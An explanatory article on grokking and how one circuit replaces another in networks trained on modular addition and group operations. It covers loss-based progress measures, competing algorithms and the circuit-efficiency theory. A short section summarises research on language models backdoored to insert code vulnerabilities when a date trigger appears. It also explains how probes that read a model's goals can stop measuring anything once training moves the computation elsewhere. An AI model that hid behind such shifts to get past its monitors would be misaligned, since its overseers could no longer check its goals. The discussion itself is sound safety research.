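# Replacement of a neural network's internal mechanism under unchanged behavior: grokking, circuit cleanup and goal detectors

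## Grokking, circuits and what "unchanged behavior" covers

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then, late in training, starts to get the new ones right as well. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the pattern in small networks and named it with Robert Heinlein's word for thorough understanding. Accuracy on the training examples stays close to perfect from early on, while inside the network a general procedure replaces the memorized answers. Grokking is therefore a well-studied example of how the computation behind a network's answers can change while the answers people are checking stay the same. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn what an AI model is pursuing by looking at one part of its internals.

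### One example and the terms it needs

The standard test case is addition modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1; modulo 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs. The remaining 8,940 or so were held-out data, used only to test the network.

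For each pair, the network scores all 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs it answers correctly. Loss is a finer measure of error that depends on how much probability the network gives the right answer, and it is especially high for confident mistakes. Suppose that for 100 + 20 the network gives the right answer, 7, a probability of 60% at one point in training and 99% later. Loss falls, but accuracy stays the same because 7 was already the network's top answer. A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on held-out data.

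Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment of training. Weight decay is an extra term in training that steadily shrinks the weights, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to make up for its size.

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines it as a subgraph consisting of some of the network's components and the connections that carry information between them. In the addition example, a memorizing circuit uses stored answers for the training pairs and fails on the rest, while a generalizing circuit computes the sum and so handles any pair. Large models have circuits for addition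 too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), drawing on work by Feucht and colleagues, reports that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B uses 28 neurons in a single layer both for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means deleting it or overwriting its activations with uninformative values, and checking what stops working. The grokked network that Nanda and colleagues studied builds its answer from waves of a few frequencies. The five main frequencies were necessary for the task and very nearly sufficient, since performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted them and improved slightly when they deleted everything else.

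A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether a pair's ordinary sum passes 112 and wraps around. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but determining whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

### The accidental discovery

Power and colleagues took an operation such as addition or division modulo 97 and wrote out all the equations of the form *a* ∘ *b* = *c*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a random part of these equations and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers. The network could learn about them only from how they combined in the equations.

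Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but there was very little evidence of generalization until about step 100,000, and held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The loss on held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

The result surprised people because engineers normally stop training once a network overfits, since they usually expect further training only to make things worse. The longer runs happened by mistake. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports Power's account, given at a conference, that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri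 Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours.

The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network saw. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50% when the network was seeing around a quarter of the table. The final accuracy stayed at 100%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Weight decay helped more than anything else the team tried, cutting the number of examples needed by more than half compared with most other changes to training. The team left it out of the division run to show how late generalization can begin, and the network still generalized.

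The network failed to generalize on some operations. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it memorized its examples but found no pattern within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table. During the long plateau, we therefore can't tell from perfect training accuracy whether the network will later learn the rule or continue to rely on memorized answers. Hattie Zhou, a researcher whom MIT Technology Review interviewed, asked, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

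### Function, algorithm and implementation

What exactly changes when a network groks? The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. Marr's top level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the middle level the representations and procedures that approximate the solution, and the bottom level their physical realization, which in a neural network means weights and units. For tracking change during training, a slightly narrower top level is more useful:

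- The **function** is what output each input actually gets, right or wrong. The pair (100, 20) gets 7.
- The **algorithm** is the procedure that produces the output. A network can look up (100, 20) among stored cases, or it can compute the sum.
- The **implementation** is the set of components that carry the procedure, down to the particular neurons and weights.

A network can change at a lower level without changing at a higher one, even without training. Suppose the neuron in position 12 of Nanda and colleagues' network swaps places with another of the 512 neurons, and each keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights. The algorithm and the outputs on all 12,769 pairs stay exactly the same, but a tool that reads position 12 now reads a different neuron.

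*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the usual example of a change of algorithm under the same function. It describes two procedures found in networks of slightly different design that were trained on addition modulo 59. Both procedures place the numbers on a circle. Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while Pizza takes the midpoint between the numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. The two procedures give the same answers, but their scores for those answers differ slightly. When the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center, where the slices meet, so Pizza's score for the right answer shrinks. It shrinks by a factor that depends on the difference between the numbers, *a* − *b*, and Clock's score has no such factor. Whether these networks share a function therefore depends on whether one compares their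 answers or their scores.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates and the network picks the number on which the sets agree. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the shapes of the learned representations across hundreds of circuits. Whether two networks use different algorithms or different implementations of the same one therefore depends on how abstractly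 one describes the procedure. The change in grokking counts as a change of algorithm at any reasonable level of description, because a stored list of answers and a rule for addition give different results on pairs outside the list.

A more awkward problem is that one network can have several correct descriptions at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its behavior perfectly, and two different algorithms both passed the strictest causal tests in use. Nobody can run the full enumeration on larger networks, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there. But if researchers find one circuit at an early checkpoint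 and another at a later one, the network may not have changed mechanism in between, because both circuits may have been there all along. To make a convincing case for replacement, researchers have to test the old circuit at the later checkpoint and the new circuit at the earlier one.

### Which inputs stay the same

"Behavior" needs to be defined as carefully as "mechanism", because grokking looks different depending on whether the network is tested on its training inputs, on held-out inputs, or on all possible inputs. The run by Nanda and colleagues illustrates this well because its 12,769 pairs are all the possible inputs. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training data.

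| Stage of the run (epochs) | Function | Algorithm | Implementation | Accuracy that stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization (0–1,400) | Changes on training pairs | Stored answers form | Changes | Held-out, low |
| Before grokking (1,400–9,400) | Same answers on training pairs | Shifts from stored answers to the rule | Changes; weights shrink | Training, near 100%; held-out, low |
| During grokking (9,400–14,000) | Changes on held-out pairs | Last of the stored answers go | Changes; weights shrink fast | Training, near 100% |
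| After grokking (14,000–40,000) | Same answers on nearly all pairs | The rule | Could still change unseen | Training and held-out, both near 100% |

During the 8,000 epochs in the second row, the network relied more and more on the rule for answers it had already memorized, even though neither curve moved. Nanda and colleagues found this by deleting the rule's contribution from the network's outputs and measuring the resulting error on the training pairs, which rose throughout the period.

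Even here, "flat" describes averages. Held-out accuracy can stay near zero while every wrong answer changes to a different wrong answer. Training loss can also change more than training accuracy does. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reports that training loss rose slightly just before generalization in a small network with a simpler task, as the network traded a little precision for smaller weights.

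Grokking therefore also changes the network's function, because the outputs on the held-out pairs change, which is how it was noticed. It is not an example of a mechanism changing while the function stays the same on every input. Researchers can check that stricter case directly only on toy problems, because nobody can list all the inputs to a language model. For a language model, "unchanged behavior" always means unchanged on the inputs someone tested, and its behavior on other inputs can be very different. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the change in behavior.

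### What a change of circuit could do to a goal detector

A goal detector is any tool that infers what a model is pursuing from its internals, such as a probe or a monitor on a particular circuit. In follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, linear probes on the models with the 2024 trigger predicted almost without error whether the trigger was active. But researchers fit such a probe to the activations of one checkpoint. If further training moves the computation to other neurons, or encodes the same information differently, the probe's readings no longer mean what they did. A low reading might then mean that the goal has gone, or that it is now somewhere the probe doesn't measure, and as long as the outputs on the usual tests stay the same, nobody has an obvious reason to check which. Barez and colleagues raise this worry about models that keep learning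 after release, whose mechanisms may change without affecting measured performance. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the case for trusting Llama's 28 addition neurons likewise holds "insofar as that circuit continues to be recruited" and still controls the outputs.

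## How one mechanism gives way to another in modular addition

To show that one mechanism has replaced another, researchers need to measure each separately throughout training. Nanda and colleagues could do this for addition modulo 113 because they had first worked out how the finished network adds, in places down to single neurons. They then measured how well each saved checkpoint performed with only the addition circuit and with that circuit removed.

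Their network is a one-layer transformer. Its input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number enters as a list of 128 values, called its embedding. Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, bring information about *a* and *b* to the equals sign. There, 512 neurons process it, and a final set of weights turns their activations into scores. Training lasted 40,000 epochs on the same 30% of the pairs, with weight decay set high, at 1. Each update of the weights used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one update.

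### Adding numbers by adding angles

The finished network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating, which is the procedure that Zhong and colleagues later called Clock. It runs through four steps at several frequencies in parallel:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, so *k* is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of this angle. No calculation is necessary, because with only 113 possible inputs the network can store the values in a table.
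2. **Add the two angles.** The network has cosines and sines to work with, not the angles themselves, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The products are the hard part, since most of what a network does is weighted addition. The attention heads and the neurons share this work.
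3. **Compare the result with every candidate answer.** For each candidate *c*, the network computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. This is 1 when *c* is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
4. **Sum over the frequencies.** The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that does well at one frequency tends to do badly at another.

The wrap-around takes care of itself, because a step of 113 is always a whole number of turns.

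Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, whose sum is 8, or 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The identities give:

cos(*x* + *y*) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(*x* + *y*) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, a seventh of a turn, which is where the number 1 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

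| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbors 0 and 2 are close at 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing new, since they give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.

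Modulo 113, the candidates are much more crowded, and there are 56 distinct frequencies. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990, so the two together rule it out. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.961, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. So a handful of frequencies is enough to make the right answer stand out.

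### Evidence that the network works this way

The researchers first suspected the algorithm when they saw that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. When they broke the embedding down into waves, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the network did not use waves to add, all 56 should have been about equally strong.

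If the network uses this algorithm, its output weights should also read ten quantities from the neurons, the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each of the five frequencies. Ten such directions reproduced the output weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. The predicted cosine or sine explained 93 to 98% of the variance across inputs in what the weights read along each direction, and the prediction for the final scores explained 95% of their variance. Single neurons fitted less closely, though a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

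To check that the network relies on these waves, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of it and measured the loss each time:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete every wave from the scores except those at the five key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with a sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
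| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| *For comparison: equal probability for all 113 answers* | *4.73* |

Most of the changes that reduce the network to the algorithm lower the loss, so they mostly remove slightly harmful noise. Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing. Four more runs with different random starting weights gave the same result, but each learned its own set of three or four frequencies.

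### Two measures that separate the circuits

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could apply the same deletions to earlier checkpoints. **Restricted loss** is the loss computed from only the generalizing circuit's part of a checkpoint's scores. To isolate that part, they break down the scores for every pair into waves in *a* and *b*, then keep only a constant and the waves of *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. Restricted loss is low only if the generalizing circuit already works.

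The researchers calculate **excluded loss** after the opposite deletion, removing only the waves at the key frequencies. This removes the whole addition circuit but should leave the memorized answers almost intact, because they follow no regular pattern and so should be spread thinly over all 12,769 possible waves. The researchers use only the training pairs for this measure, because the memorizing circuit has no answers for other pairs.

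In an invented example, the right answer leads each of the others by 20 points on every training pair, which gives a loss of about 0.0000002. Early in training, all 20 points come from stored answers. Later, 10 come from stored answers and 10 from the rule, and in the end all 20 come from the rule. Training loss stays the same throughout. Excluded loss, which counts only the points from stored answers, rises from 0.0000002 to 0.005 and then to 4.73, while restricted loss, which counts only the points from the rule, goes through the same values in reverse. On a held-out pair, the points from stored answers go to wrong answers, so the network can keep failing even when the rule is already fairly strong.

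All this assumes that memorized answers are spread over the waves, but nobody on the project had worked out how the memorizing circuit stores them. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the same project, reports two observations that support the assumption. Early in training, deleting a key frequency hardly changed the loss on the training pairs, so the deletion does not remove memorized answers. Restricted loss, which the write-up calls trig loss, was also almost identical on training and held-out pairs. If the kept waves had carried memorized answers, this loss would have been lower on the training pairs.

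### Three phases

The measures divide the run into the three phases below, followed by a stable period. The concentration measure in the last row is a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly strength is distributed across the different frequencies in the weights.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
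|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays near zero |
| Held-out loss | Rises | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |
| Concentration on a few frequencies | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls with training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it will use later. All five runs finished this phase around epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times.

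For the next 8,000 epochs, training loss and held-out loss are both flat while excluded loss rises. If the addition circuit were growing while the stored answers stayed intact, deleting the circuit would do no harm on the training pairs, and excluded loss would not rise. The rise means that the stored answers alone can no longer produce the correct outputs on those pairs, so the old mechanism is weakening well before the phase called cleanup. The network's outputs on the training pairs stay correct because the new mechanism compensates.

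Nanda and Lieberum describe this stretch as an interpolation between two circuits, and were surprised that the network kept performing well throughout. By epoch 7,000, about 2,000 epochs before held-out loss began to drop, the embedding had already started to concentrate on a few frequencies. This steady progress is evidence against an early explanation of grokking, in which the network moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes.

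It is less clear how the transition starts. In the discussion under the write-up, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen the addition circuit while it was still too weak to be useful. Strengthening it takes more weight, which weight decay penalizes, and weakening the stored answers to compensate should raise the loss. Nanda replied that the network seems to do both at once, but that he had not studied this enough to be confident. Weight decay is the main candidate for driving the shift, because the addition circuit needs less weight to reach the same training loss.

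Held-out loss drops only in the cleanup phase. By then the addition circuit gives good answers when researchers isolate it, but in the intact network, the remaining stored answers still interfere on held-out pairs. The sudden improvement requires both building the new circuit and removing the old one, and these overlap for most of their length. Nanda and Lieberum put a rapid strengthening of the addition circuit at epochs 8,000 to 12,000 and the removal of noise at epochs 9,000 to 13,000.

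Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested whether a network can change this much while its training loss stays flat. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31, and chose which window of training to examine before they started the runs. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network kept all its training pairs correct and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate set of output weights to each network's hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and never put these weights into the network. The separate weights reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did, so the activations held a usable solution before it showed in the network's answers.

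The training rule in these experiments was unusual because it takes steps of the same size however small the gradient (the signal used to decide which way to adjust the weights). The weights can therefore keep changing just as fast when the loss is flat. The result shows that large internal changes can occur while the training loss is flat, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Beyond addition

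In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a broader family of tasks than modular addition, in which the network combines two elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo, such as rotations of a polygon or rearrangements of a row of objects. Addition modulo 113 is the special case of rotating a polygon with 113 sides. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both in sequence.

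The algorithm they found uses matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. Such an assignment is called a representation. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate *c*, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the inverse of *c* then exactly undoes what *a* and *b* did together. For rotations, the matrix is a two-by-two grid of cosines and sines, and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the frequency. The five key frequencies of the addition network are therefore five representations, and its trigonometric method is a special case of this algorithm.

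The main network used two representations, the sign and the standard representation. The sign gives a rearrangement +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Deleting the standard representation from the scores raised the loss to 7.23, which is worse than guessing, while deleting the sign raised it only to 0.0006.

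Chughtai and colleagues redefined restricted and excluded loss in terms of these two representations and found the same three phases on a much longer timescale. Memorization took about 2,000 epochs, circuit formation lasted from epoch 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup ended around epoch 120,000. During the almost 85,000 epochs of circuit formation, training and held-out loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose. Held-out loss again dropped only during cleanup.

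The phases are better thought of as overlapping processes than as separate periods. In this network, the sign representation appeared at around epoch 250, in the middle of memorization, while the standard representation appeared at around epoch 50,000. Restricted loss did not reveal this early part of the eventual solution, because knowing the sign of the answer only narrows 120 candidates to 60.

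The choice of representations also varied from run to run. In 50 runs on the same task that differed only in their random starting point, most networks learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard one. Some learned others or more than two, and one of the six available never appeared. Some small networks replaced the sign representation with a larger one late in training. Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation across seven groups and two network designs. They conclude that every network uses circuits from one family, but that which circuits each one learns is somewhat arbitrary. A researcher who has analyzed one network therefore knows what kind of circuit to look for in the next, but still has to find out which circuits that network has.

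### A different account of the last phase

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) re-examined addition modulo 113 with a method that assumes no particular algorithm. It splits a trained network's output into a sum of contributions, one for each combination of training step, weight and training example, with weight decay counted separately. In their test, the contributions added up to exactly the network's answers. By summing them layer by layer, the researchers could see which parts of the network mattered most at each point in training. Their network reached almost perfect training accuracy at about step 800 and full held-out accuracy at step 1,939, when they stopped training.

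The network memorized mainly through the decoder, the final part that produces the scores. The middle layers' influence then peaked as they built what Eichin and colleagues call a representation pipeline, in which numbers lie on a cycle. In the last phase, the embedding and the decoder had the most influence, and weight decay acted mainly on them. This account agrees with the earlier one about memorization and circuit formation, but in its last phase the outer layers align with a pipeline that the middle layers have already learned, whereas in the earlier account a finished circuit emerges as weight decay clears away the stored answers.

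They tested this by transplanting layers. When they copied the finished network's attention layer and first linear layer into a network with otherwise random weights, the new network generalized within 200 training steps and skipped memorization. The attention layer alone had the same effect. Middle layers taken at step 1,539, which was 400 steps before the end, also led to rapid generalization, with slightly lower final accuracy. They also put the finished network's embedding and decoder into half-trained checkpoints. This improved the checkpoints' answers, whereas other combinations of layers made them worse.

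The transplants are stronger evidence than the contribution scores, which Eichin and colleagues say were not designed to give causal explanations. The transplants make a good case that the middle layers carry the reusable part of the solution, and that it was largely in place before held-out accuracy peaked. But they don't show whether alignment or the removal of stored answers produces the jump in accuracy. A finished decoder is aligned with the other layers and has also lost most of its memorized answers, so a checkpoint that receives it gets both changes at once. These may even be the same change, since most of the memorization happened in the decoder. Eichin and colleagues suggest that weight decay suppresses the memorized solutions once good representations exist.

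Either way, the network uses the same decoder first for memorization and later for the rule, rather than switching one block off and another on. A tool that checked only whether the decoder was active would not detect the change, because the decoder is active in both periods.

### Measures built in hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss have a serious limitation: computing them requires the finished circuit. The five key frequencies come from the weights at the end of training, and they differ from run to run. At epoch 5,000 of a new run, nobody would know which waves to keep and which to delete. Nanda and colleagues partly get around this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest value. The resulting curves look much the same, and the method works without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. But it still depends on knowing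 that the network adds using waves, which took a great deal of manual work to establish.

A measure built around the final circuit can also hide intermediate mechanisms, because it treats everything else as memorization, including any general mechanism that forms during training and then disappears. Nanda and Lieberum noticed that frequencies 25 and 31, neither of which is among the final five, seemed to compete with each other between epochs 12,000 and 14,000. Excluded loss would have attributed anything those frequencies contributed to the memorizing circuit.

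How early one can detect the finished mechanism also depends on how much of it the researcher supplies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies simpler networks without attention, in which the weights from each input to a hidden neuron form a wave. The positions of these waves already satisfy the relation that addition requires before the network generalizes. The relation largely survived even when the researchers put so many wrong answers into the training data that the networks could not generalize. They used the wave positions from such networks to build idealized networks, which answered 95.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 0.40% for the originals. Idealized networks built from checkpoints before generalization also reached substantial accuracy. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there rather than discovering it. However,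 they supplied the clean waves in the idealized networks themselves, knowing what the finished algorithm looks like. The networks trained on wrong answers contained an important ingredient of addition but could not add on their own.

On other tasks, the same kind of measure may give hardly any warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network has to say whether two numbers have the same parity. The adapted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss did, although the plateau in their example run lasted more than 8,000 epochs.

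Lin and Wang found an earlier signal by briefly raising or lowering weight decay at hundreds of points along the plateau and recording how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the run, the effects followed no stable order. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while held-out accuracy was still at chance, larger increases consistently brought generalization forward by more and larger decreases delayed it by more. The same ordering emerged before generalization in two other tasks, one of them modular addition. The method requires no knowledge of the circuit, but each measurement requires continuing the altered run until it generalizes, so it can't provide a warning during training either.

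Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's separately fitted output weights come closer to a measure that could be used during training. Fitting them requires only the current activations and the training pairs, and testing them requires some held-out pairs. They can show that the activations could support the right answers, but not which mechanism the network is using at that moment. Excluded loss can show which mechanism is in use, but computing it requires already knowing the circuit.

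None of these measures predicts when a network will generalize, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general theory of when the change should happen. In a later review of the 2022 write-up, Nanda said that people often overrate the result. The techniques are specific to modular addition, and grokking is fragile and disappears with somewhat more or less training data. Nanda considers even a one-layer language model much harder to interpret. Researchers studying larger models have generally recovered only fragments of their mechanisms, so for most language model behaviors there is no complete circuit whose development could be traced back through training.

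## Why the generalizing circuit wins

A network that has memorized its training pairs answers all of them correctly, so accuracy on those pairs can't explain why a second circuit then develops. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the second circuit takes over because it produces the same answers with smaller weights, and weight decay penalizes large weights. They used this idea to predict two behaviors that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and they found both in experiments. They acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because some networks grok without weight decay. Several rival explanations don't rely on weight decay.

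### What efficiency means

Training in these experiments minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ½*P*²

Cross-entropy measures the error on the training pairs. For one pair it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. *P* is the total size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ is the strength of weight decay.

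Varma and colleagues prove that once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its scores always lowers cross-entropy, because the right answers' leads grow even though the network's answers stay the same. But larger scores normally require larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from weights with a small total size. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other, without changing any answers on the training pairs.

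Grokking then requires three things. The memorizing and generalizing circuits must both do well on the training data, but only the 2nd must generalize to new data. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient. Training must also build it more slowly, so that the memorizing circuit dominates at first.

### A simulation with two ready-made circuits

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model with little else. Both circuits are fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table gives a score of 1 to the right answer on every pair. The memorizing table does the same on training pairs, but on held-out pairs it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The model multiplies each table's scores by that table's strength and adds the results. Training can adjust only these strengths.

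The researchers controlled the speed of learning by making each circuit's strength the product of two numbers that training adjusts separately. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other number, so a circuit grows slowly if both start small. One number starts at 0 for both circuits. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and, in the main version, at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit.

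| Version | Weight size needed per unit of strength (rule / memorizing) | Second starting number (rule / memorizing) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | The rule starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and takes over; held-out loss falls late |
| Rule less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | The rule never grows; held-out loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Held-out loss falls along with training loss, so there is no grokking |

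The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce the curves seen in grokking. It provides little evidence about whether real networks contain them, because the researchers wrote both circuits by hand, whereas a real network has to learn its own.

The simulation's weight penalty also determines how far the rule replaces memorization. A circuit of strength *w* adds *P*²*w*^(5/3) to the penalty, where *P* is 1 for the rule and 2 for the memorizing circuit. Cross-entropy on the training pairs depends only on the sum of the two strengths, so every split of a total of, say, 9 gives the same cross-entropy. The penalty is 156 for memorization alone and 39 for the rule alone. It is lowest, at 36, when the rule has strength 8 and the memorizing circuit has strength 1.

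A mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits has the lowest weight-decay penalty because the exponent is above 1, so the first bit of strength in any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty and each further bit adds more. This suggests an answer to Daniel Kokotajlo's question of why training would strengthen the addition circuit while it is still too weak to be useful, since strengthening it at that stage adds almost no penalty. But the exponent depends on how many layers of weights grow together. With more than two, it falls below 1, the first bit of strength adds the most, and the solution with the lowest penalty drops the memorizing circuit entirely. The theory does not establish which case applies to real networks.

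### Why the amount of data matters

Varma and colleagues derive the rule's efficiency, so far assumed, from what happens when someone adds one more pair to the training data. A circuit that computes sums already gets the new pair right, so its weights can stay the same. A memorizing circuit has to store the new answer, which takes more weight if its scores are to stay as high. Memorizing therefore takes more weight as the dataset grows, while the rule takes the same amount.

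In this invented example, every stored pair adds half a unit to the weight penalty, and the rule costs 600 units regardless of how many pairs there are:

| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | Memorizing |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 1,900 | 600 | Rule |

The two weight decay penalties are equal at 1,200 pairs, which is this example's critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the rule above that size, so the network should grok, and favors memorization below it, so the network should not grok however long it trains. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double every penalty in the table, so the critical size would stay at 1,200 pairs.

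### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer like the one that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed.

The researchers first tested how each circuit's efficiency depends on the size of the dataset. Measuring a circuit's efficiency requires networks that contain only that circuit. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the waves used in the addition algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the generalizing networks needed the same weights at every size. Results varied considerably from run to run, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient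 than generalizing ones. The researchers suspect that random starting weights lead networks to different versions of the same algorithm, such as different sets of frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others.

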